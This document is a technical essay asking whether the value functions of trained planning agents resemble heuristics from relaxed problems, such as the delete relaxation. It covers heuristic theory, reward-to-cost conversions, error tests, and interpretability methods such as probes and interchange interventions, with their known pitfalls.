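# Do the value functions of trained planning agents work like heuristics from simplified problems?

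## Planning heuristics, simplified problems and value functions

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Most planning problems have too many possible situations for a computer to examine them all, so planning programs rely on a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far each situation is from the goal. Planners often get this estimate by solving an easier version of the problem and using the length of that solution. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which improve through trial and reward, learn a similar estimate called the value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation. Unlike a planner's heuristic, whose formula its designers can write down, a trained value function is usually a large set of numerical weights that compute a formula nobody chose.

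### States, plans and search

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an action turns one state into another. *Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) sets out the usual model, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of goal states, a list of the actions available in each state, a rule giving the state each action leads to, and a positive cost for each action. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. If every action costs 1, the lowest-cost plan is the shortest. The true cost of a state s, written h*(s), is the cost of the lowest-cost plan from s to a goal state, and it is infinite if no plan exists.

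A heuristic is a function h(s) that estimates h*(s). Search programs use it to decide which state to expand next, where expanding a state means generating every state one action away. *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (Wissow and Asai, 2023) describes the standard algorithms as differing only in the number they use to rank the states waiting to be expanded. Write g(s) for the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to s. Dijkstra's algorithm expands the state with the lowest g, without considering the goal. Greedy best-first search expands the state with the lowest h, without counting g. A* (pronounced "A star") ranks states by g + h, the estimated cost of a whole plan that passes through that state. Other weightings of g and h are also common. One of Bonet and Geffner's planners ranks states by g + 5h, which usually produces a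 worse plan but finds it sooner.

A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true cost, so that h(s) ≤ h*(s) for every state. Pearl (1983), in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, restates the main result that the first plan A* completes with an admissible heuristic is optimal. Until then, some state waiting to be expanded always lies on an optimal plan. Its g + h never exceeds the cost of that plan, so A* expands it before accepting a higher-cost plan. A* must also expand every state it can reach whose g + h stays below the optimal cost. Higher admissible heuristics are therefore better, and one that is zero everywhere gives the search no guidance.

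Consistency is a stricter property. A consistent heuristic is zero at the goal and never falls by more than the cost of the step taken:

h(s) ≤ c(s, s′) + h(s′)

where s′ is the next state and c(s, s′) the cost of getting there. Add up this inequality along a cheapest plan and the result is h(s) ≤ h*(s), so every consistent heuristic is admissible. The reverse does not hold. Note that the condition limits only how fast the estimate may fall. It may rise by any amount from one state to the next.

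### Heuristics from easier problems

A relaxation is a version of a problem with some constraints dropped, and the length of its shortest solution serves as a heuristic for the original problem. For example, the length of a robot's shortest route through a maze on a square grid depends on all the walls, and finding it takes a search. Without the walls, the length is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the robot and the exit, which takes one addition to compute. Walls can never shorten the route, so this number never exceeds the true distance.

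Pearl generalized this idea. His main example was the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 board with one empty square. The best-known heuristic for it, the Manhattan distance, adds up the number of rows and columns between each tile and its proper place. People accept at once that this sum never overestimates the number of moves needed, without checking every position. Pearl traced their confidence to an imagined puzzle in which tiles can move on top of each other. In that puzzle, each tile can move directly to its place, so the sum is the exact number of moves needed. In the real puzzle, the tiles block each other, which can only add moves.

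He found the same pattern in the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. The rest of a half-finished tour must be an unbranched path through the remaining cities. If the path is allowed to branch, the problem becomes finding the shortest network of roads that connects those cities. This network is called the minimum spanning tree, and a computer can find it quickly.

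Pearl also proved that the exact cost of a relaxed problem is always a consistent heuristic. The relaxed problem allows every step from s to s′ that the real problem allows, at the same cost or less. Taking such a step and then following the best relaxed plan from s′ is one way to solve the relaxed problem from s, so the best relaxed plan from s cannot cost more than that. This is the inequality above. Pearl concluded that if people discover heuristics by consulting relaxed models, that would explain why most heuristics people invent are both admissible and consistent. He was inferring the process behind an estimate from the estimate's properties, and for people his only support was the exercise of trying to invent a counterexample. Researchers studying a trained network can also examine its internals.

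Dropping a constraint does not always make a problem easier to solve. Pearl's counterexample is an 8-puzzle in which tiles may also jump diagonally, as in checkers. This puzzle is more relaxed than the original but may be no easier, because there are more moves to consider at every turn. Adding constraints can also simplify a problem, as when a driver considers only motorways. An estimate based on the solution to such a problem is either exact or too high.

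Abstraction also gives an easier problem, by merging all states that differ only in some ignored detail. Every real plan is still a plan in the merged problem, so the optimal cost of the merged problem is again a lower bound. The best-known use of abstraction is the pattern database, a table of exact costs for every abstract state. Culberson and Schaeffer (1998) built such tables in *Pattern Databases* for the 15-puzzle, the 4 × 4 sliding-tile game. One table tracks the empty square and seven tiles that belong along two edges of the board, and treats the other eight tiles as indistinguishable. That leaves about 519 million patterns, compared with about 21 trillion positions in the full puzzle (half of them reachable). The program worked backwards from the goal to compute the smallest number of moves from every pattern to its target, which was at most 61.

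During the search, a program looks up the current position in one or more of these tables and uses the largest number it finds. On a standard set of 100 positions, this cut the number of states searched by a factor of 1,038 compared with the Manhattan distance. *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* (Felner, Korf and Hanan, 2004) also describes the tables as precomputed exact costs of subproblems. Pattern databases differ from the maze with its walls removed in a practical way that will matter for networks. A program computes a pattern database once, before the search, and then only looks up values, whereas it computes most relaxation heuristics from scratch in every state.

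### The delete relaxation

Pearl's relaxations came from human insight into particular puzzles, though he also sketched how a machine might derive them. A general planner needs the mechanical version, since it receives a problem it has never met and has to find the heuristic itself. What makes this possible is a standard language for stating problems, STRIPS, which dates from 1971. A state in STRIPS is the set of facts that are currently true. An action a consists of three lists: pre(a), the preconditions that must hold before anyone can use it; add(a), the facts it makes true; and del(a), the facts it makes false. Using a in a state s gives the new state

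(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

that is, s with the deleted facts taken out and the added facts put in. The goal is a set of facts that must all be true at the end.

Pearl relaxed the sliding-tile puzzle by dropping preconditions. According to Geffner, in *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition*, later planning research built on Pearl's intuition but dropped the delete lists instead. In the late 1990s, Drew McDermott and the team of Bonet, Loerincs and Geffner introduced heuristics extracted automatically from the problem statement. In the delete relaxation, actions make facts true but never make any false. A robot that moves from one room to another is in both rooms, and a key picked up from the table is both in the hand and on the table. The cost of the cheapest plan in this relaxed problem is h⁺(s). Because h⁺(s) is the exact cost of a relaxation, it is admissible and consistent.

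h⁺ is hard to compute. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. Without deletions, and with preconditions that only require facts to be true, finding *some* plan is easy, because facts stay true once achieved and no action can do harm. Finding the *shortest* such plan remains NP-hard, even if every action has one precondition and adds one fact, because a single action can help with several goals at once and choosing the smallest set of helpful actions is itself hard. Betz and Helmert (2009), in *Planning with h+ in Theory and Practice*, showed that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even produce an admissible heuristic that always stays within a constant factor of h⁺.

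Planners therefore use cheaper substitutes. Bonet and Geffner start by giving each single fact p a cost, counted from the state s:

cost(p) = 0 if p is true in s; otherwise the smallest value of c(a) + cost(pre(a)) over all actions a that add p

This leaves open what a *set* of preconditions costs, and there are two simple answers. Taking the cost of the most expensive fact in the set gives h_max. Taking the sum over all facts in the set gives h_add. In both cases the heuristic is the cost of the set of goal facts G:

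h_max(s) = max of cost(p) over all p in G

h_add(s) = sum of cost(p) over all p in G

To compute either, a program sets the cost of every true fact to 0 and of every other fact to infinity, then applies the rule repeatedly until no cost changes. The running time is polynomial in the number of facts and actions. h_max is admissible, because achieving a whole set of facts can never cost less than achieving the hardest one. It is often far too low, because it ignores all the other goals. h_add includes every goal but treats them as independent, so it counts a step twice when two goals share it.

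Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, describe a third estimate, h_FF, which avoids much of the double counting by building a relaxed plan. The program starts with the facts true in s, adds everything that the available actions can add, and repeats this layer by layer until all the goals have appeared. It then works backwards from the goals, picking an action that adds each one, then actions that add the missing preconditions of those actions, and so on until it reaches s. h_FF is the number of actions picked. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that the backward pass never has to revise a choice, because no two actions can conflict without deletions, so the procedure takes polynomial time. The relaxed plan need not be the shortest one, and its length can depend on how the program breaks ties.

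For every state the estimates stand in this order:

h_max ≤ h⁺ ≤ h*, with h⁺ ≤ h_add and h⁺ ≤ h_FF

Both h_add and h_FF can underestimate or overestimate the true cost h*, so neither is admissible. Hoffmann and Nebel found that h_FF was usually lower than h_add on their test problems.

Inadmissibility has not hurt these heuristics much in practice. In the 1998 planning competition, Bonet and Geffner's planner HSP, which used hill climbing guided by h_add, solved 82 of the 140 first-round problems, while the other three planners solved 63 or 64 each. HSP often took longer or found longer plans than its rivals, and it came second in the smaller second round. Hoffmann and Nebel's FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner at the 2000 competition.

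### A robot in a corridor

A small example shows how the estimates differ. A robot starts in cell 3 of a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It can move one cell left or right at a cost of 1, and its goal is to visit cells 1 and 5. In STRIPS, the facts are at(1) to at(5) and visited(1) to visited(5). Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 has the precondition at(3), adds at(4) and visited(4), and deletes at(3).

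The shortest real plan walks two cells to one end and then four cells to the other, so h* = 6. In the delete relaxation, at(x) stays true once the robot has reached cell x. The robot can move from 3 to 2 to 1 and then, because at(3) is still true, from 3 to 4 to 5. This takes four actions, so h⁺ = 4. Each end is two moves from the start, so h_max = 2 and h_add = 2 + 2 = 4. The relaxed plan used to compute h_FF also has four actions.

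The pattern of the errors says more than the single numbers. Here are the estimates along the cheapest plan, as the robot goes to the left end first:

| Robot in cell | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h* | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| h⁺ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| h_add | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| h_max | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

h⁺ leaves out the walk back to the middle, and nothing else. Its error is 2 at the start, 1 after the first step, and 0 once the left end is done and only one goal remains. For two steps the robot makes real progress while h⁺ does not move. h_max even rises as the robot gets closer to finishing, because the far end is getting farther away and h_max registers only the far end.

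If the goals are instead the two cells on the robot's right, 4 and 5, the robot walks two steps and passes through cell 4 on the way, so h*, h⁺, h_max and h_FF are all 2. h_add sums the distances to the two cells, 1 and 2, for a total of 3. This exceeds h*, so h_add is not admissible. It is also not consistent, because after the first step only cell 5 remains, one step away, and h_add has dropped from 3 to 1 on a move of cost 1.

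The missing walk back is not a quirk of toy problems. Betz and Helmert wrote special-purpose programs that compute h⁺ exactly in several standard test domains, and compared it with the true cost on tasks of realistic size. A selection of their results:

| Task | h* | h⁺ | h_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 7 (carrying balls between two rooms) | 47 | 33 | 2 |
| Blocksworld 9-0 (restacking blocks) | 30 | 16 | 9 |
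| Blocksworld 14-1 | 36 | 27 | 6 |
| Logistics 17 (delivering packages) | 42 | 42 | 6 |
| Miconic 28-4 (an elevator with passengers) | 92 | 92 | 3 |

In the Gripper task, a robot with two grippers must carry 16 balls to the other room. This takes 47 actions: 16 pick-ups, 16 drops and 15 trips between the rooms. In the relaxation, one trip puts the robot in both rooms permanently, so the total is 33. The 14 missing actions are all trips back to a room the robot has already been in, as in the corridor. In the Logistics and Miconic tasks, by contrast, h⁺ is exact. The delete relaxation's error depends heavily on how often a problem forces an agent to undo or repeat actions.

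The accuracy of h⁺ reduces the number of states a search expands. On one Blocksworld task with a true cost of 28, A* expanded 360 states with h⁺ and about 1.2 million with h_max. Betz and Helmert also found fast exact algorithms for h⁺ in some domains, including Blocksworld and Gripper. A network trained on a single domain might therefore compute h⁺ there, even though computing it is hard in general. The general hardness result does make it very unlikely that one network could compute h⁺ quickly for every STRIPS problem.

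### From cost to value

Reinforcement learning describes the same situations in terms of reward. The agent receives a number after every step and learns to make the total large. Its policy is the rule or network that chooses its actions. Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, give the standard definition of the value function for a policy π:

V_π(s) = the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, starting from s and following π

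Here R₀, R₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The optimal value V*(s) is the value under the best policy. In practice the true function is unknown, so the agent learns an approximation. The critic is the network, or part of a network, that outputs this estimate during training. The training algorithm uses the estimate to determine whether the policy's actions turned out better or worse than expected.

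To turn a planning problem into a reward problem, give the agent a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. Without discounting (γ = 1), a plan of n steps earns −n in total. The best policy takes the shortest plan, which has h*(s) steps, and therefore

V*(s) = −h*(s)

In the corridor with a goal at each end, the optimal value at the start is −6. If actions have different costs, a reward of minus the cost at each step gives the same result. An optimal value function is therefore a perfect heuristic with its sign reversed.

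Discounting bends the scale. The agent now collects −1, −γ, −γ² and so on for h*(s) steps, and this geometric series adds up to

V*(s) = −(1 − γ^h*(s)) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the value at the start of the corridor is about −4.69 instead of −6. However far away the goal is, the value never falls below −1/(1 − γ), which is −10 for γ = 0.9 and −100 for γ = 0.99. Long distances get squeezed together near that floor. With γ = 0.99, a state 300 steps from the goal has a value of about −95.1 and a state 400 steps away about −98.2. The order of the states survives, and the formula can be inverted to recover the distance:

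h*(s) = log(1 + (1 − γ)V*(s)) / log γ

A small error in a learned value will become a large error in distance when the goal is far away. Discounting can also make the comparison misleading. Negating an exactly correct discounted value function and reading it as a cost gives an underestimate for every state more than one step from the goal. The function would look admissible, like the cost of a relaxed problem, even though it involves no relaxation.

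The choice of reward matters too. Some researchers give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The optimal value is then γ^(h*(s) − 1), which again shrinks with distance. Without discounting, this value is 1 for every state from which the goal is reachable, so it contains no information about distance.

A critic also differs from h*, regardless of scale, because it normally learns the value of the agent's current policy, and that policy makes mistakes. If the corridor robot wastes two steps by turning round too early, the correct value for its policy is −8, while the optimal value is −6. Once the discount is undone and the value is read as a cost, a perfectly accurate critic never underestimates h*, whereas the exact cost of a relaxation never overestimates it. This difference might help tell the two apart, although h_add and h_FF can err in either direction.

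Bellman's equation defines the optimal value of a state as the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. The rule for h_max and h_add has the same form, and Bonet and Geffner point out that their procedure is essentially the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. But the heuristics have one unknown per fact, while Bellman's equation has one per state, and n facts can combine into as many as 2ⁿ states. For the corridor, the heuristics therefore have 10 unknowns instead of up to 1,024, but the procedure does not represent which facts can be true together.

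Researchers can build a planning heuristic into a learned value function. Gehring and colleagues converted heuristics such as h_FF to the discounted scale, then trained a network to learn only the difference between the heuristic and the optimal value. After training on Blocksworld problems with 2 to 6 objects, the resulting value function improved search on problems with up to 50. A relaxation is therefore a useful first guess at a value function, but because the researchers supplied it, this result is not evidence that a network would arrive at one unaided.

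Geffner sorts evaluation functions by their origin. Programmers wrote them by hand for chess, reinforcement learning agents learn them by trial and error, and planners derive them from a relaxed (simplified) model. He saw learned value functions as a method for low-level tasks without large state spaces. Networks have since learned to evaluate positions in chess and Rubik's cube, but what they compute to do this is an open question. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that trained systems will come to use relaxation. Do the value functions of trained planning agents resemble heuristics from simplified problems in the values they output, the errors they make and the computation that produces them? If so, what does that imply about where an agent's objective is stored?

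## What would count as a relaxation inside a network, and how to test for it

A value function could work like a relaxation in three senses. The values claim is that the network's outputs match the costs of some simplified problem. The errors claim is that the network is wrong where the relaxation is wrong, in the same direction and by about the same amount. The computation claim is that the network computes its value by solving the simplified problem, so some of its activations (the numbers its units produce while it runs) represent steps of that solution.

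Evidence for one claim is often no evidence for the others. A stored table of h⁺ costs would satisfy the values claim and the errors claim but not the computation claim, because looking up an entry doesn't solve the relaxed problem. The computation claim can also be true when the other two are false. Gehring and colleagues built a value function that adds a learned correction to a planning heuristic, and a network might learn to do the same without being designed to. Its output could then be nearly exact and show none of the relaxation's errors. In the corridor example, where a robot must visit both ends of a row of five cells, the network would only need to add the distance to the nearer end to h⁺, because the relaxation leaves out the walk back. So even a network with perfect outputs might contain a relaxation, which we could detect only by examining its internals.

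### Any consistent heuristic is the cost of some relaxation

Pearl proved that the exact cost of a relaxed problem is always a consistent heuristic. Every consistent heuristic is also the exact cost of some relaxed problem, so the claim that a trained agent's value function works like a heuristic from a simplified problem is empty unless we specify which relaxation we mean.

The proof needs a definition of relaxation in terms of states and actions. *A New Result on the Complexity of Heuristic Estimates* (Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta, 1992) treats a problem as a graph whose nodes are states and edges are actions. Dropping a constraint adds edges, and sometimes nodes. The slides of Stanford CS221, an introductory AI course, define a relaxation as any change that lowers costs, and treat a missing edge as one with infinite cost.

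Now take any heuristic h that is consistent and never negative. For every state s, add one new action to the original problem, a shortcut that leads straight to the goal and costs h(s). All the old plans still work at their old cost, so the new problem is a relaxation. Its optimal cost from s is at most h(s), because the agent can take the shortcut immediately. To see that no plan is cheaper, suppose a plan takes ordinary steps from s₀ = s through s₁, s₂ and so on to s_k, and then the shortcut from s_k. It costs

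c(s₀, s₁) + … + c(s_{k−1}, s_k) + h(s_k)

By consistency, the last two terms add up to at least h(s_{k−1}), so replacing them with h(s_{k−1}) cannot increase the total. Repeating this k times leaves h(s₀), so the plan costs at least h(s₀). The same bound holds for plans that reach the goal without a shortcut, because h is zero at the goal. The optimal cost of the new problem is therefore exactly h(s) in every state s.

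This test is very easy to pass. In a problem where every action costs 1, give each goal state the value 0 and every other state a random number between 0 and 1. No action can lower the value by more than its cost of 1, so the values are consistent, and they are the exact costs of a relaxed problem. An untrained network also passes if its outputs are limited to that range and goal states are given the value 0.

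*03 Heuristic Search*, teaching notes for the University of Melbourne course COMP90054, uses a looser definition that requires only that the simplified problem's optimal cost never exceed the original's. Under this definition, every admissible heuristic comes from a relaxation, whether or not it is consistent. In one exercise, a robot must carry balls to room B, and the heuristic is the number of balls not yet there. The notes count this as a relaxation whose simpler "problem" is to find the size of a finite set.

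The shortcut problem simplifies nothing, because its description contains every heuristic value and nobody could write it down without already having h. Pearl warned that "relaxation without simplification is a futile excursion", and Hansson and colleagues proved a version of this. Suppose the only way to solve a relaxed problem is an A* search guided by a heuristic from a second, still more relaxed problem. They showed that this two-level search must expand every state that A* must expand when it applies the second heuristic directly to the original problem. The intermediate relaxation therefore saves no work, and they concluded that a relaxed problem is useful only if there is an efficient algorithm for solving it.

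The values claim is informative only if the simplification is compact. The rule should be much shorter than the table of values it explains, and it should apply unchanged to states and problems that nobody used to choose it. "Ignore all delete lists" qualifies because this one short instruction covers every STRIPS problem.

Researchers should also state the rule in advance, because there are many compact rules to choose from. The five-cell corridor has eight possible moves, each of which deletes one fact. Ignoring any subset of these deletions gives a relaxation, so even this toy problem has 2⁸ = 256 such relaxations, some with identical costs. With that much choice, a determined researcher will find one that fits a network even if the network doesn't use a relaxation.

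### Which way a critic errs

A perfect critic and the delete relaxation err in opposite directions. Write C_π(s) for the expected cost of reaching the goal from s under policy π. Every run that reaches the goal is a real plan, so its cost, and any average of such costs, is at least h*(s):

h⁺(s) ≤ h*(s) ≤ C_π(s)

In *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics*, Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues (2023) describe the same two bounds in the context of training. An admissible heuristic gives a lower bound on the true cost, and the cost of any known plan gives an upper bound.

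The contrast disappears where the policy is optimal or the relaxation is exact, as h⁺ was on the package-delivery tasks that Betz and Helmert studied. The useful test states are those where h⁺ is well below h* and C_π is well above h*.

In practice, a trained critic can underestimate costs without using a relaxation. If training episodes stop after 100 steps, for example, no run ever costs more than 100, so the critic learns too low a cost for distant states. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, train on the lowest of several noisy cost estimates, which tends to be too low. A network fitted by squared error also gives an average cost to states it cannot distinguish, which is too low for the far ones and too high for the near ones.

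A single overestimate doesn't rule out a relaxation either. Núñez-Molina and colleagues point out that a model trained to copy an admissible heuristic loses admissibility, because its copying errors include overestimates as well as underestimates. A tendency to underestimate is at best weak evidence for a relaxation.

### Testing the errors

The simplest test is to sample states for which a planner can compute h*, undo the discounting in the network's values, and count how often the estimates are too high and how often too low. The test can also count how often the estimate falls by more than the cost of the step between neighboring states, which violates consistency. An exact relaxed cost would never overestimate h* or violate consistency, but h_add and h_FF can do both.

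When testing for consistency, the size of the violations is more informative than their number. Along an optimal plan with steps of cost 1, the true remaining cost falls by exactly 1 at each step, which is the most that consistency allows. A tiny amount of random noise added to a perfect estimate will therefore make about half of those steps violate consistency.

A more specific test compares the network's errors with the relaxation's errors. Let v(s) be the network's estimate of the cost, and fit the regression

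h*(s) − v(s) = a + b · (h*(s) − h⁺(s))

The left side is how far the network underestimates the true cost, and the bracket on the right is how far h⁺ does. If the network outputs h⁺, then b = 1 and a = 0. If it outputs the true cost, both are 0. A critic of a poor policy may give a negative b, because an agent is likely to make the most mistakes on problems that require backtracking, where h⁺ is furthest below the true cost.

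Along the best plan in the corridor, h* runs 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and h⁺ runs 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Here is how four imaginary networks would score on those seven states:

| What the network outputs | Correlation with h⁺ | b | b, with h* added to the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| h⁺ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| h* | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| three quarters of h* | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0 |
| h* discounted at γ = 0.9, with the discount left in | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

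A high correlation with h⁺ is weak evidence that a network uses a relaxation. A network that outputs the exact true cost, with no relaxation, has a correlation of 0.95 with h⁺, because both quantities are large far from the goal and small near it. Any other quantity that tracks distance to the goal will also correlate with h⁺. The discounted network's correlation is even higher, at 0.97, because discounting flattens long distances and h⁺ happens to be flat at the far end of this plan.

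The simple regression can also give misleading results. A network that outputs three quarters of the true cost gets b = 0.54, although its error has nothing to do with delete lists. It underestimates the cost of distant states most, and in the corridor those are also the states where h⁺ is wrong. Adding h* as a second explanatory variable corrects this, and b drops to 0. It does not fully correct the result for the discounted network, whose error grows nonlinearly with h*, so the discount must be removed first. In a real experiment, the test states should include many with the same h* and different h⁺. The regression cannot be used on tasks where h⁺ is exact, because the relaxation has no error to compare with the network's.

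Single steps are more informative than whole plans. In the corridor, the output of a network that computes h⁺ would stay the same for the first two steps and then fall by 1 at each of the next four, while the output of a network that computes any fixed fraction of the true cost would fall by the same amount at all six. A general tendency to underestimate would not easily explain an output that stayed flat at only the first two steps.

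It would still not distinguish h⁺ from h_add, which gives the same seven numbers along this plan. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to look beforehand for cases where they differ, such as the one with both goals on the robot's right.

### Changing only what the relaxation ignores

All the tests so far are observational, and distance to the goal can confound any of them. A more direct test changes the problem in a way that alters the true cost but cannot alter the relaxed cost.

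Suppose the corridor has a door between each pair of neighboring cells. All the doors are open at the start, each one swings shut behind the robot, and reopening it takes one action. The robot must now reopen two doors to walk to one end and back, so the true cost at the start rises from 6 to 8. In STRIPS, moving through a door deletes the fact that it is open. The delete relaxation ignores this deletion, so h⁺ stays at 4. A network that solves the delete relaxation should give the same value with or without the self-closing doors.

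A network that is broken or insensitive to its input would also show no change, so the experiment needs a second edit that changes h⁺. Adding a sixth cell at the right-hand end and moving the right-hand goal there raises h⁺ from 4 to 5 and h* from 6 to 7. A network whose output changes with the extra cell but not with the doors has the pattern of the delete relaxation.

This works only for networks that receive the rules of the problem as part of their input. A network trained on a single game has the rules built into its weights, so its input can't indicate that the doors now close. The equivalent test for such a network is to compare states that match on either h* or h⁺ and differ on the other. With the robot in cell 1 and only cell 5 left to visit, both h* and h⁺ are 4. With the robot in cell 3 and cells 2 and 5 left to visit, h* is still 4, but h⁺ is 3. A network that estimates true distance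 should give these two states the same value, and one that uses the delete relaxation should rate the second as closer to the goal.

### Probing for intermediate costs

The computation claim is about what happens between input and output. A program that computes h_add or h_max first works out a cost for each fact and then combines these costs. If a network does something similar, its activations should contain the costs of individual facts. In the corridor, these would include separate values for the distance to the left end and the distance to the right end.

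The standard tool for this is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If it predicts the quantity well on new states, the activations contain the quantity in an easily readable form. But a good score can also have other causes, and researchers have developed a control for each of the common ones.

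The probe may be computing the quantity itself. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarizing earlier work, notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that is computable from the input, so accuracy means little without a baseline. In the corridor, suppose the input has one number per cell, which is 1 where the robot stands and 0 elsewhere. A linear probe on the *raw input* recovers the distance to cell 5 exactly, with the weights 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Finding the same distance inside the network would then show nothing about what the network has learned. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained baseline probes on the raw observation alongside those on the activations of a Sokoban-playing network. They also kept the probes small, with 160 parameters in the smallest, to limit what the probes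 could compute themselves.

A probe may succeed because of the network's architecture rather than its training. Even a network with random weights combines its inputs in many ways, and some of those combinations will be useful to a probe. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) uses a randomly initialized model as the baseline that a trained model has to beat. For a value function, the baseline would come from probing an untrained copy of the same network.

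A probe may also succeed by memorizing its training examples. The usual check is to train a second probe on shuffled labels and subtract its score from the first probe's. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a clean result on a task about whether a count is odd or even: the real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time, while those trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50%.

The most relevant control for testing relaxations comes from work on language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from a model's internal state partway through its reasoning. Success rates differed by position in the text, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper compared these probes with probes trained on labels shuffled only among states at the same position. The real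 probes scored higher by an average of 0.28 and 0.26 for the two models tested, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Distance to the goal is a confound for a value function, as position was there. A probe can predict h⁺ fairly well from any network that estimates h* well, because h⁺ and h* are closely correlated. The matching control is to shuffle the h⁺ labels among states with the same h*. If the original probe does no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it was only detecting distance.

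A probe that passes all these controls shows that information is present, but not that the network depends on it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed this formally in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* by constructing a small network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a network may store a quantity in a different layer or in a nonlinear form that a linear probe cannot find.

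### Swapping an intermediate cost between two runs

To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers change that quantity inside the network and see how the output changes. Geiger and colleagues developed a precise form of this test, called the interchange intervention. They explain it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum somewhere, and then adds z. Researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 5, 6), which gives 15. They then run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations that supposedly store x + y with those from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the network now outputs (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

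An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on its variables have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network's activations. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps that give the predicted output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory and uses this measure for approximate matches.

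The same experiment can test for a relaxation. Let L and R be the robot's distances to the left and right ends of the corridor, with both ends still to visit. In the first run the robot is in cell 3, so L = 2 and R = 2. In the second it is in cell 2, so L = 1 and R = 3. Now copy only the activations that stand for R from the second run into the first. The predicted output depends on how the network combines the two distances:

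| How the network combines L and R | Robot in cell 3 | Robot in cell 2 | Cell 3 with R from cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_max: the larger of L and R | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| h_add (here equal to h⁺): L + R | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| h*: L + R + the smaller of the two | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Probes could not have distinguished these three networks, because all of them contain L and R. The networks differ only in how they use the two distances, which is what the swap tests. The swap also helps distinguish a network that computes its values from one that has memorized them. In a five-cell corridor with both ends still to visit, L and R always add up to 4, so no real state has L = 2 and R = 3. A network that had memorized a value for each state would have no stored value for this combination, so we would not expect it to output 5.

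*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be capable of being wrong. Probes address only the first condition, while swaps also address the second. The third raises a difficulty similar to the shortcut proof. If an algorithm matches a network except on a few inputs, a more complicated algorithm with those exceptions written in will always match perfectly. We can say that the network is making a mistake on those inputs only if we prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit.

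### How a swap can mislead

The hard part of the experiment is finding where the network stores R. Networks usually spread a quantity over many units that also carry other information. In experiments that Geiger and colleagues recount, researchers searched a trained network for an algorithm that compares two pairs of objects. They could not match the algorithm's steps to sets of individual units, but succeeded after rotating the coordinates used to describe the activations. The usual method, distributed alignment search, therefore trains a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables until the swaps give the predicted outputs.

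This training can go wrong in much the same way as the search for a fitting relaxation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm matches any network if the mapping may be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption is that the network solves the task, but they got a match without it in their experiments. Their mappings reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy between language models with random weights and an algorithm that works out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. Because the models had learned nothing, the algorithm must have come from the mappings. A match is therefore uninformative unless researchers limit the mapping in advance, just as the claim about values is uninformative unless they name the relaxation.

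Most researchers respond by allowing only linear mappings, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that these can mislead too. A false match needs two unrelated directions in activation space, which a linear mapping can tie together. One direction separates the inputs by some feature, and the other pushes the output where the experimenter wants it. The paper uses a made-up grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman … are"). English has no such rule and the language model tested does not follow it, yet swaps through a learned linear mapping changed the verb as if it did.

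In a more realistic case, they looked in Llama 3.1 8B for the step of carrying the one in two-digit addition. Their mapping controlled the tens digit very well. But deleting the part of the activations that the mapping used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so that part was hardly necessary for addition.

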